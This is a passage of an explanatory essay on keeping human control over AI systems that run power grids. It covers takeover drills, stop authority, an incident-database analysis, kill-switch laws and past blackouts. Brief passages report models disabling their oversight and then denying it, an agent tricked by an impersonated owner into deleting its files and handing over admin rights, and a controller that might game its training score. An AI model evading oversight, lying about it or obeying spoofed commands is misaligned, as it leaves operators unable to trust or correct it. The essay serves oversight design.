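A written promise that operators can take over is worth little unless somebody has watched them do it. For the four lines, a simulator could replay the first trip and remove the AI at the same moment, without telling the crew beforehand. The pass marks might be:

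| Criterion | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time to take over | The crew orders enough load shedding by minute nine |
| Service level | No line carries more than 300 MW after minute ten, the crew cuts no more than 120 MW, and the hospital keeps its supply |
| Duration | Crews hold these limits for 24 hours, including two shift changes |

A crew that misses any mark fails. The 120 MW limit allows some mistakes but prevents a crew from passing by blacking out half the city. The duration should match the longest time the company might need to repair or replace the AI, so 24 hours would be too short if the supplier could take three days.

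A few passes are weak evidence of a high success rate. If six crews each take the test once and all pass, the true success rate could still be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. Testing all six every three months gives 24 results a year, and 24 passes would raise that lower limit to 88%. Showing a success rate of at least 95% would require 59 passes without a failure, or about two and a half years of testing. These figures assume that the drills are equally hard and the crews equally good.

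The crews' test results should limit what the AI may do. If crews have passed only with 800 MW on the corridor, the AI should not run it at 900 MW, because if it failed, they would have to manage a flow they have not shown they can handle. The permission should expire after perhaps six months, or sooner if the company installs a new model, changes the network or cuts staff. The company should then lower the flow gradually, because switching the AI off on the expiry date could cause an emergency that the crews are not prepared to handle.

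Under a similar rule in aviation, American pilots generally can't carry passengers unless they have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. The idea has no track record with AI. It would also give a company a financial reason to make the test easy, so someone outside the operating department should set the scenarios and judge the results.

### When practice costs more than it saves

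Manual practice leads to worse results if the AI is better at the job. In the Norwegian study, inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they had the AI and in 39.5% when they used it. If the AI caused that difference, doctors would miss polyps in seven or eight more patients for every 100 they examined without it for practice.

Practice and tests can also cause accidents. In 1967 a Delta Air Lines DC-8 crashed near New Orleans while its crew practised landing with two engines throttled back, killing all six people on board and 13 on the ground. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started.

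Whether live practice is worth the risk depends on how often the AI fails. Suppose manual operation leads to one serious error every 2,000 hours, compared with one every 10,000 hours for the AI. Practising for 2% of the year, or 175 hours, then causes 0.07 extra errors a year. If practice cuts the chance that a crew mishandles an AI failure from 20% to 10%, and the AI fails twice a year, practice prevents 0.2 errors a year. If the AI fails only once in five years, practice prevents 0.02 errors a year, which is fewer than it causes.

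That comparison treats all errors as equally harmful. If a mistake after an AI failure does ten times as much damage as one made during practice in calm conditions, live practice is worthwhile even if the AI fails only once every 14 years. Companies can make practice less risky by scheduling it when demand is low and the lines have spare capacity, and by using simulators for anything dangerous. They would still need occasional live tests, since a simulator can't show that a real switch has seized or a telephone number is out of date. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

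### Functions that nobody can run by hand

Some functions are already beyond manual control. The F-16 is aerodynamically unstable, and no pilot can react fast enough to fly it without its computers, so its designers gave it redundant computers instead of a manual backup. The response to a fall in grid frequency is also automatic, because people can't act in 1.6 seconds. For failures this fast, Bainbridge wanted reliable automatic protection whatever it cost. She argued that nobody should build the process if such protection was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

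The fallback in these cases has to be another controller, preferably a simple one that doesn't depend on the AI's supplier. The test should disconnect the AI and check whether that controller keeps the system within its limits. Operators should still practise the slower tasks, such as recognising that the fallback is running, reducing the flow and calling in staff.

Many functions fall between these extremes because people can run them, but less precisely than the AI. Suppose an AI controls 5,000 home batteries with a combined output of 100 MW. An operator can't send 5,000 separate commands but could switch the batteries in five blocks of 20 MW. This would waste some energy and might require lowering the power limit on the lines. The operating rule should state the specific fallback, such as "hold the corridor at 700 MW and switch the batteries in blocks", instead of "revert to manual control",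 which the crew cannot do.

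## Deciding in advance who may order a stop

A crew that can take over from an AI still needs permission to do so, and ten minutes before the lines trip is too late to ask for it. A rule on authority has to settle who may stop what, on what evidence, who must hear about it, who reviews the decision, and what protects an operator who stops in good faith but turns out to be wrong. For the four lines, it might read:

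| Question | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| Who may stop what | The shift operator may block any command or disconnect the AI from the corridor. A power station may leave the grid only with the regional coordinator's agreement, unless staying would damage it |
| On what evidence | Directly wired readings above 300 MW on two lines, and no AI remedy that will work in time |
| Who must hear about it | The coordinator at once, and the AI's vendor within an hour |
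| Who reviews it | Somebody from outside the control room, within a week |
| Protection | No discipline for a stop that met the evidence test, even if it proves unnecessary |

The readings used to decide on a stop should bypass the AI. Perez warns that an AI system can corrupt the evidence for stopping it, and cites experiments in which models disabled their oversight and then denied doing so.

### Operators, managers, coordinators and the state

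| Who holds the authority | Main advantage | Typical delay | Suitable stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line operator | Is already watching the system | Seconds to minutes | Blocking a command or disconnecting one controller |
| Senior manager | Can weigh the effects on the whole company | Minutes to hours | Withdrawing the AI from all the company's sites |
| Shared system's coordinator | Can see the effects on other companies | Minutes | Ordering load cuts and deciding who may leave the system |
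| The state | Can bind every company at once | Usually days | Withdrawing a faulty product that many companies use |

Requiring a manager's approval can use up the time available. In the illustrative distribution used earlier, 58% of crews order load shedding by minute nine. If they must first spend three minutes reaching a manager, only 32% do so by then.

California gave front-line staff more authority after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Perez explains that any refinery employee may now recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. An employee who smells gas can therefore recommend a shutdown without knowing how to shut the unit down safely.

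People who have the authority to order a stop may not use it. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but they do so only about 3% of the time, according to a Flight Safety Foundation project that Perez cites.

A coordinator is better placed than an individual company to decide who may leave a shared system. In the earlier example, a power station that disconnects to protect its turbines raises the load that must be shed from 100 MW to 160 MW. Grid coordinators already must order load cuts when necessary, but AI agents that run across several companies' systems have no equivalent coordinator. When the Conficker computer worm spread from 2008, antivirus firms, domain registries and service providers formed a voluntary coalition to contain it. A participant complained that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

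A grid controller hosted in the cloud could pose the same problem, because the grid company, the vendor and the cloud provider can each stop only part of it. Perez found no AI law that requires such companies to cooperate in stopping a system, and proposes a plan that binds all of them before the system goes into use. A grid company could write much of such a plan into its contracts now.

The state is usually too slow to stop a cascade, but it can prevent the next one. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, Europe on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The American order let aircraft already in the air land first. A similar order could withdraw a faulty grid controller from every city that uses it, while giving each city time to switch to its fallback.

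A state's mistakes also affect everyone at once. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order for treating every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed, but the government issued another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

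The system has to verify that a stop command comes from someone authorized to give it. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an AI agent's owner, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed him its administrative privileges.

### Protecting an operator who stops in good faith

An operator who fears dismissal may wait too long. With the costs used earlier, where a justified stop prevents $5 million of damage and a needless one costs $1 million, stopping is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above about 17%. But suppose the operator has a 20% chance of losing their job after a needless stop, and only a 5% chance after failing to make a justified one, because the company would blame the AI. The operator is then more likely to keep their job by waiting unless the chance of failure is above 80% (20 / (20 + 5)). If the company cuts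 the risk of dismissal after a needless stop to 1%, the operator's threshold also falls to about 17%.

An operator may instead have an incentive to disconnect the AI at the first sign of trouble if they will absorb the blame for a system they barely control. Perez borrows the term "liability sponge" for a person in that position.

The legal protections Perez describes would not obviously help a grid operator who disconnected an AI that was working properly. American workers may refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most advanced AI from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk.

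A company can provide the protection itself by judging the operator's decision on what the operator could have known at the time. The operator should have to report the stop promptly, and the protection should not cover recklessness or malice. It should apply equally to an operator who had good reason to leave the AI running, because otherwise stopping it would always be the safest choice for the operator.

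### What happened in 1,400 AI incidents

Harmful AI systems usually keep running, according to Perez's analysis of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents. Perez dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product only after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it.

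Institutions accounted for most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew the system in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system worked in only 32.

Among the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an existing stop in 340 but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing:

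| Type of case | Number | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Societal harm | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Informational harm | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical harm | 64 | 20% | 80% |
| All types of harm | 632 | 80% | 20% |
| Agentic systems, all types of harm | 35 | 14% | 86% |

The figures for physical harm and agentic systems are the most relevant to infrastructure. They suggest that the authority to stop an AI will often achieve little unless engineers also build a way to stop it. Many companies may lack one. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

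But Perez's physical cases are few and varied, and they offer little direct evidence about power grids. Of the 51 that lacked the technology, 18 involved chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice, and 15 involved vehicles.

Because the database contains only reported incidents, the 80% figure also isn't the rate at which people fail to stop harmful AI. Cases where an operator quietly disconnects a failing controller in time are probably missing from it.

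The classifications are uncertain too. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez settled disagreements by rules fixed in advance. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the models had agreed, and changed five. The large share of incidents attributed to missing authority depends partly on his decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, although he accepts that reliable technical screening does not exist either.

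### Seven binding provisions in 40 instruments

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and one in Vietnam. The survey makes the law on infrastructure look sparser than it is. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or corporate commitments. Perez deliberately left out laws on existing activities that now use AI, such as those that give grid coordinators and aviation regulators their stopping powers.

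Only the EU, Vietnamese and older South Korean laws provide for stopping an AI system in operation. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The law does not name a lead agency, so two ministries could make conflicting requests about the same grid controller. Vietnam requires developers and providers to suspend or recall a system when necessary after a serious incident, and also lets government agencies order this. Perez found that no instrument specifies the sequence for carrying out a stop.

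### Laws on infrastructure operators

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to build in the stop control described earlier. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that Regulation 2026/1744 revised the schedule for several high-risk duties. The duties for critical infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027, so in December 2026 grid companies still have a year to prepare.

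It is unclear whether the category covers a learned controller that runs a grid from day to day. A recital in the 2024 Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it but that it can function without. The Act's general definition is broader and includes components whose failure endangers people. Share trading is not in the category, and railways and aircraft come mainly under their own safety laws.

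The Act requires a company that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The company must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, and inform the provider and then the authorities. The Act does not specify how much evidence an operator needs to order a stop or whether a manager must agree. Perez points out that no public authority may use the Article 14 stop control. The provider has up to two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and most cascades end long before then.

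A grid company that substantially modifies a vendor's controller may become the provider under the Act, with the duty to provide a stop, even if the vendor still runs the underlying model. The company may then be unable to carry out a stop itself, so its contract should require the vendor to stop the model on request.

Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) mainly limits government restrictions on computing. As enacted, it also requires companies that use AI systems to control critical infrastructure to develop a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of recognised standards. An earlier version of the bill would have required the ability to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, but lawmakers removed that provision, so it is wrong to cite the Act as a shutdown law.

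Trading rules are more specific, and they apply whether or not a program uses AI. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to a market to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be erroneous. The broker must control these safeguards itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. These automatic limits would stop many faulty programs sooner than a person could.

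EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which covers algorithmic trading, requires firms to have a kill switch. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses, and its compliance staff must always be able to contact the people who can use the switch. A similar law for grids could require a company to be able to cancel every AI command that equipment has not yet carried out, and to have somebody on shift with the authority to do so.

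### Laws on model developers

American bills on stopping AI mostly target companies that develop the largest models. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require these companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and it applies to an operator offering such a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

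A specialised grid controller would probably cost far too little to qualify. The bill matters to a grid company mainly if the company relies on a large general-purpose model, because a federal order could make that model unavailable overnight. In writing its rules, the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and it could require companies to be able to switch dependent operations to a backup. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause disruption and economic harm "if it's triggered too aggressively or without clear standards".

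Perez credits the bill with including a review procedure. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime, and the department would have to answer within five days. But the order would have no time limit or conditions for resuming service, and the department could not issue it until an incident had happened.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers. Lieu will also join the House leadership. Both changes improve the prospects for a new version, though President Trump could veto it.

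Two other bills share the name AI Emergency Button Act. ITPro reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one on 16 September, and that Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a separate House bill on 24 September.

The Frontier Act, a House bill introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could act before harm occurs, but restricting development would not necessarily stop a model that customers already use. Without a dedicated law, the government relied on export controls for the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to suspend two models.

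### Whether residents should have a right to override

The people who lose power or wait at a crossing may notice harm that the operator doesn't measure. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes giving them a share of the authority over automated buildings, power grids and traffic signals. It would work at three levels:

- **Operator stop.** Engineers on duty may pause the system for up to four hours if there is an immediate danger.
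- **Municipal pause.** A designated city official may pause it for up to 72 hours if measures of fairness, accessibility or service cross agreed limits.
- **Civic board hold.** A board that includes community representatives may suspend it for up to 30 days if the harm is material, persistent or systemic.

At each level a tested fallback takes over. For power cuts, fairness could be measured by a disparity ratio:

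disparity = share of demand cut in the protected group / share of demand cut among everyone else.

If a cut removes 12% of the electricity demand of people with medical or accessibility needs and 8% of everyone else's, the ratio is 1.5. This is above the illustrative limit of 1.2, so the city may intervene.

Mushkani tested the idea in simulations. With an ordinary cost-minimising controller, the ratio was 5.61. The fallback cut the same total, 76.5 megawatt-hours, but lowered the ratio to 0.69, so the protected group lost proportionally less than others. In a traffic simulation, pedestrians' median wait fell from 90 to 56 seconds, while vehicles' average delay rose by 6 seconds.

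These results support fairer control rules more than they support a residents' override. All the data were synthetic, and software triggered the fallback, so the simulations don't show how well a civic board would use its power. If the city wrote the same limit into the original controller, it might get most of the benefit without anyone having to stop the system.

Giving more people the power to order a stop also increases the number of needless stops. Suppose 20 neighbourhood boards can each suspend a city's grid controller, and each has a 1% chance of doing so needlessly in a given month. If they act independently, the chance of at least one needless suspension is 18%. One neighbourhood's decision could also shift power cuts onto another that had no say. Each additional person with this authority gives attackers another identity to steal. Pranks are also a problem on railways. Greater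 Anglia, a British train company, counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018.

Current law gives residents very little say. The EU AI Act lets people complain to the authorities, but the authorities need only take the complaint into account. Its right to an explanation of AI-assisted decisions does not cover critical infrastructure.

Railways use a compromise. On modern trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides where it is safe to stop. Residents could likewise have a right to raise an alarm about a grid controller and get a prompt answer, while trained operators decide whether to disconnect it. The answer is essential because people who don't get one may act on their own. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train pulled the alarm, saw no response and climbed out onto the track.

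A civic board is better suited to decisions that can wait, because it could not meet in the ten minutes before a line trips. It could decide beforehand which districts the AI may cut off first, and it could suspend a controller that repeatedly cuts off the same district.

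## Choosing during a cascade whether to intervene

An operator with the authority to stop a controller, or to cut off customers, still has to judge whether doing so will help. Acting costs something, it may not work, and it may cause a new failure. A simple rule weighs these against each other. Act if

(p0 − p1) × L > C + e × M

- **L** is the large loss the operator fears.
- **p0** is the chance of that loss if nobody acts, and **p1** is the chance if the operator acts.
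- **C** is the action's certain cost.
- **e** is the chance that the action starts a new failure, and **M** is what that failure would cost.

The alarm threshold described earlier rests on the assumption that acting on a true alarm always helps. This rule does not, so its left side can be negative. For example, if disconnecting the AI would also stop the batteries relieving the four lines, it might raise the chance of a cascade from 5% to 60%. Disconnecting it would then be wrong however little it cost.

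### 1,500 MW against 61,800 MW

On 14 August 2003, a failure in northern Ohio spread to eight American states and Ontario, cutting off 61,800 MW of load in an area of about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concluded that operators could have averted the blackout by shedding 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before one critical line tripped.

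With C at 1,500 MW and L at 61,800 MW, shedding the load was worthwhile if it cut the chance of collapse by at least 2.4 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 7.6%. If shedding also had a 5% chance of causing a new 10,000 MW failure, it had to cut the chance of collapse by at least 3.2 points.

| What the operator counts | C + eM | L | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All load lost | 1,500 MW | 61,800 MW | 2.4 points |
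| The same, with a 5% chance of a 10,000 MW failure | 2,000 MW | 61,800 MW | 3.2 points |
| Only the local company's customers | 1,500 MW | 12,080 MW | 12.4 points |
| Energy, if the cut lasts 2 hours and the blackout 12 | 3,000 MWh | 741,600 MWh | 0.4 points |

The third row uses that afternoon's demand on the system of the local company, FirstEnergy. If FirstEnergy ignored everyone else's losses, it would need about five times as large a reduction in risk before acting. The durations in the last row are illustrative, but some customers waited four days for power, so counting only megawatts and ignoring how long outages last probably understates the case for shedding load.

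Nobody can tell by intuition whether a risk has fallen by two percentage points or four, but a simulation can make the decision easier. If it shows that losing one more line would start a cascade and that shedding load first would prevent it, the operator only has to judge whether the chance of losing that line is more than about 3%. The chance is probably higher than that on a hot afternoon with two lines already out.

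### Why nobody shed the load

FirstEnergy's control room ran on ordinary software, and its alarm program failed shortly after 2:14 p.m. When no alarms came, the operators assumed nothing was wrong. Three major lines then touched overgrown trees and tripped, although none had exceeded its emergency rating.

| Time | Event | What FirstEnergy's operators made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2:27 p.m. | The Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | A neighbouring company, AEP, calls at 2:32. They have no alarm and don't pursue it |
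| 3:05 p.m. | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips at 44% of its rating | They don't notice |
| 3:32 p.m. | The Hanna–Juniper line trips at 88% of its rating | They don't notice |
| 3:41 p.m. | Star–South Canton trips for good, at 93% of its emergency rating | They accept that it is out when AEP calls at 3:45 |
| About 3:45 p.m. | Smaller lines are tripping | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
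| 4:06 p.m. | The Sammis–Star line trips, and the cascade spreads beyond Ohio | It is too late to shed load |

Two analysis tools could have shown the danger. FirstEnergy's program for testing the loss of another line was probably running, but nobody consulted it that afternoon. The regional coordinator, MISO, had a similar tool that relied on an automatic estimate of the grid's state. An analyst switched off the estimate's automatic trigger to fix a fault, forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. MISO discovered this at about 2:40 p.m., but its model still showed a tripped line as in service, and its tools were not fully working again until 4:04 p.m., two minutes before the cascade.

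Responsibility was also unclear. FirstEnergy had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners, so MISO lacked the formal authority it needed over the company. The investigators thought MISO should have issued orders anyway. MISO and PJM, the neighboring coordinator, had no joint procedure for handling a danger near their boundary. At 3:35 p.m. AEP asked PJM to arrange a 350 MW cut in scheduled power trades. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to take effect, and the line this one was meant to protect tripped six minutes after the request. The investigators found that the cut would hardly have helped anyway.

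FirstEnergy's operators believed until about 3:45 p.m. that p0 was close to zero, so they never weighed the 1,500 MW against anything. A better understanding of the possible losses would not have changed their decision, but working alarms or a look at the analysis tool might have.

The operators may have been unable to act even after they understood the danger. They had about 20 minutes, few switches that could disconnect customers remotely, and an emergency plan written for energy shortages, which involved sending staff out to operate switches. If an operator can't shed load in time, p1 is nearly the same as p0 and the rule gives no reason to try. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that shedding 500 to 1,000 MW before 3:41 p.m. would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. By 4:05 p.m., the amount needed had risen to 1,500 MW.

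### An unchecked switch in Germany

On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a double power line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass. Its staff assumed, without doing a calculation, that the grid could still survive the loss of any one element. The *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's transmission operators, found that the grid could not survive such a loss.

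The power moved onto other lines, including one that connected E.ON Netz to its neighbour RWE. At 9:41 p.m. RWE told E.ON Netz that its safety limit for this line was 1,795 amperes. The relay at RWE's end was set to trip the line at 2,100 amperes, and the one at E.ON Netz's end at 3,000. The load passed RWE's safety limit shortly after 10:05 p.m., and at 10:08 RWE asked for urgent action.

E.ON Netz's dispatchers estimated from experience that connecting two busbars in a substation would reduce the current on a line by about 80 amperes. They connected the busbars at 10:10 p.m. without simulating the effect or consulting RWE. According to UCTE's later simulation, this increased the current by 67 amperes. The line tripped at once and others followed, splitting the European grid into three parts and cutting power to more than 15 million households.

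The busbar switching triggered the cascade, although the line might have tripped a few minutes later anyway. UCTE does not count the switching as a cause, because the grid was already insecure, which fairly explains why it was vulnerable.

Between 9:40 and 10:07 p.m., the dispatchers could have used a safer remedy, which was to have power stations change their output. They had done this before in similar conditions but saw no immediate need, and after 10:07 it would have taken too long. German rules required operators to try free measures, such as switching, before paid ones, such as changing generation, which may have encouraged them to wait. The dispatchers therefore missed a chance to intervene safely, and the delay made the harmful action they later took more tempting.

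A bad switching action here would start the same cascade the dispatchers feared, so M equals L. A check is worth making if it is more likely to catch a bad action than the line is to trip during the check. A simulation lasting a few minutes would easily have met this condition at 9:45 p.m., but by 10:08 p.m. the two probabilities were much closer.

E.ON Netz said its dispatchers did not know the relay setting at RWE's end, but RWE said it had supplied the setting, most recently in 2003, and had mentioned it again by telephone that evening. E.ON's report blamed "errors of human assessment", according to Agence Europe's *E.ON seeks to clear itself by attributing blackout on 4 November* (2006). Agence Europe's *Responsibility for 4 November power cuts laid at door of E.ON* (2007) reports that the European energy commissioner blamed both two serious errors by E.ON and structural weaknesses in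 the network. UCTE's investigators relied on information from the grid companies without auditing it, and their chairman came from TenneT, a Dutch operator that had agreed to the original switching, so their account of the electrical events is more reliable than their account of what each company knew.

### Cutting the cooling at Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island, operators made the accident worse by overriding automatic protection that was working. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed.

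Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes later to replace the escaping water. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure. They had been trained to avoid filling it completely, so within about three minutes they sharply reduced the emergency flow. But the system was losing water, and steam forming elsewhere was pushing up the level in the tank. It took the operators more than two hours to shut off the leak, and about half the core melted.

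Pressure was falling, which contradicted the level reading because an overfilling system should not lose pressure. The operators relied on the instrument that matched their training.

Reducing the flow was also easy to reverse, but that didn't help because nobody saw a reason to reconsider. A reversible action needs a set time for checking whether it has worked. If the level keeps rising and the pressure keeps falling five minutes after the flow is reduced, the original diagnosis is probably wrong.

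### Damping oscillations in Spain

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 shows how an action can counter one danger while increasing another. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls it the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. Before the blackout, power swung back and forth across the grid at 12:03 p.m. and again from 12:19 to 12:22, according to Power Peak Digest. Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* gives the frequencies of these oscillations as 0.63 Hz (one swing every 1.6 seconds) and 0.2 Hz (one every five seconds). Oscillations that grow can pull a grid apart, so doing nothing was also dangerous.

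Operators in France and Spain followed a joint protocol. S&P Global reports that they reduced the flow between the two countries, set a direct-current link to a fixed power level and connected additional lines in southern Spain. The oscillations died down, but these measures left many lines carrying less power, and a lightly loaded high-voltage line raises the voltage around it. The voltage returned to between 390 and 420 kilovolts and then climbed again, but stayed within the permitted range.

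Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, which left little room below the level at which generators disconnect. Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power flow that supports voltage but does no useful work. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. If such a plant absorbs 20 units while producing 100 MW and its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 units, even if the voltage is dangerously high.

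When a generator disconnected, the grid lost whatever reactive power it had been absorbing. The voltage rose further, and more generators disconnected:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 p.m. | 355 MW disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 p.m. | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 p.m. | 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 p.m. | Frequency is falling, and Iberia loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
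| 12:33:21 p.m. | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

Automatic load shedding could not stop the collapse in Spain and Portugal, because disconnecting customers does not correct high voltage and tends to reduce the load on the lines further. Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation.

No operator could have diagnosed the problem in the 24 seconds after the first disconnection, so the useful decisions had to come in the ten minutes before it. Spain had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but operators connected them by hand. They had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and at 12:32 p.m. only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in service. The operators were probably right to damp the oscillations, but a better protocol would have had them reconnect reactors at the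 same time.

Responsibility is still in dispute. ENTSO-E assigns no liability and finds no single cause. It reports that some conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, that breaking those rules carried no financial penalty, and that many generators' protection settings broke the requirements or did not suit the grid. In June 2025 the Spanish government had faulted the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for its planning and the generating companies for poor voltage control. Red Eléctrica and the power stations' owners blamed each other. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the blackout also raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants, though the government rejected the claim that these had left the grid vulnerable. The leaders of ENTSO-E's panel came from Austrian and Hungarian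 grid operators that the blackout had not affected, which makes its technical findings more credible than those of the companies involved.

No learned controller took part in the blackout, but one could make the same mistake. The competitions described earlier reward agents for keeping spare capacity on the lines. An agent trained only on that score would treat lightly loaded lines as a success and have no incentive to respond to the rising voltage.

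### Waiting for a repair at CME

Waiting is easier to defend when the system can hold its present state. On the night of 27 November 2025, cooling equipment failed at a data centre near Chicago that runs the markets of CME Group, owner of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The failure did not involve AI. CME stopped futures and options trading. It decided not to move to its backup site because early information suggested that the interruption would be short. Most trading resumed more than ten hours later.

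CME's decision to wait was reasonable at first, because moving an exchange means reconnecting its customers and making sure that no orders disappear or execute twice. It was also Thanksgiving night, when fewer people trade. But a halt can hurt investors, who can't reduce their positions if prices move elsewhere. CME's case shows the danger of repeatedly deciding to wait without setting a limit.

Suppose a move takes three hours. The repair has a 70% chance of finishing within one hour, and otherwise takes ten. (These figures are illustrative, not CME's.)

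| Policy | Average time without trading |
|---|---|
| Move at once | 3 hours |
| Wait until the repair finishes | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 hours |
| Wait one hour, then move | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 hours |

Waiting with a time limit is the best option here, and waiting without one is the worst. In 70% of cases, waiting with a limit also avoids the risks of a move. Managers should base the limit on the first hour's information about the repair and set it before they start hoping that the next update will be better.

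### Deciding with minutes left

It is usually best to start with small, reversible actions, because they lower both C and M. In Ohio, shedding 500 MW would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of collapse by 0.8 percentage points. An operator who reconnects those customers after 15 minutes has deprived them of 125 MWh. But a small action that isn't enough can waste time, and the load FirstEnergy needed to shed rose as more lines failed. Operators should try the small action only if they will still have time for the large one.

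On an AI-operated grid, the small action would usually be to block one harmful command, and the large one would be to disconnect the controller.

Before acting, the operator should ask neighbouring operators how the action will affect them. In Germany this would have meant asking RWE how close the line was to tripping at RWE's end and whether its engineers could check the effect of connecting the busbars. If there is time for only one call, the operator should call whoever owns the other end of the most heavily loaded line. A rule can also require neighbouring operators to exchange relay settings automatically, so that nobody has to remember a figure from three years earlier.

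Operators should set a deadline for waiting and decide in advance what will happen when it passes. In 2003, American rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes after losing a line to make the grid secure against the next loss. The first major line tripped at 3:05 p.m., so the deadline was 3:35, half an hour before the cascade. The company missed it because nobody knew the 30 minutes had begun. A program separate from the AI could start a countdown whenever the grid fails the test for withstanding the loss of one more element, and display the latest time for each remedy.

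Nobody should rely on a single display. FirstEnergy's silent alarms and the valve light at Three Mile Island both reassured operators who had other evidence of trouble. Suppose an alarm system has failed unnoticed on one afternoon in 1,000, and an outside report of trouble with no matching alarm is 50 times as likely when the system has failed as when it is working. After one such report, the chance that the system has failed is about 5%, and a second, independent report raises it to about 71%.

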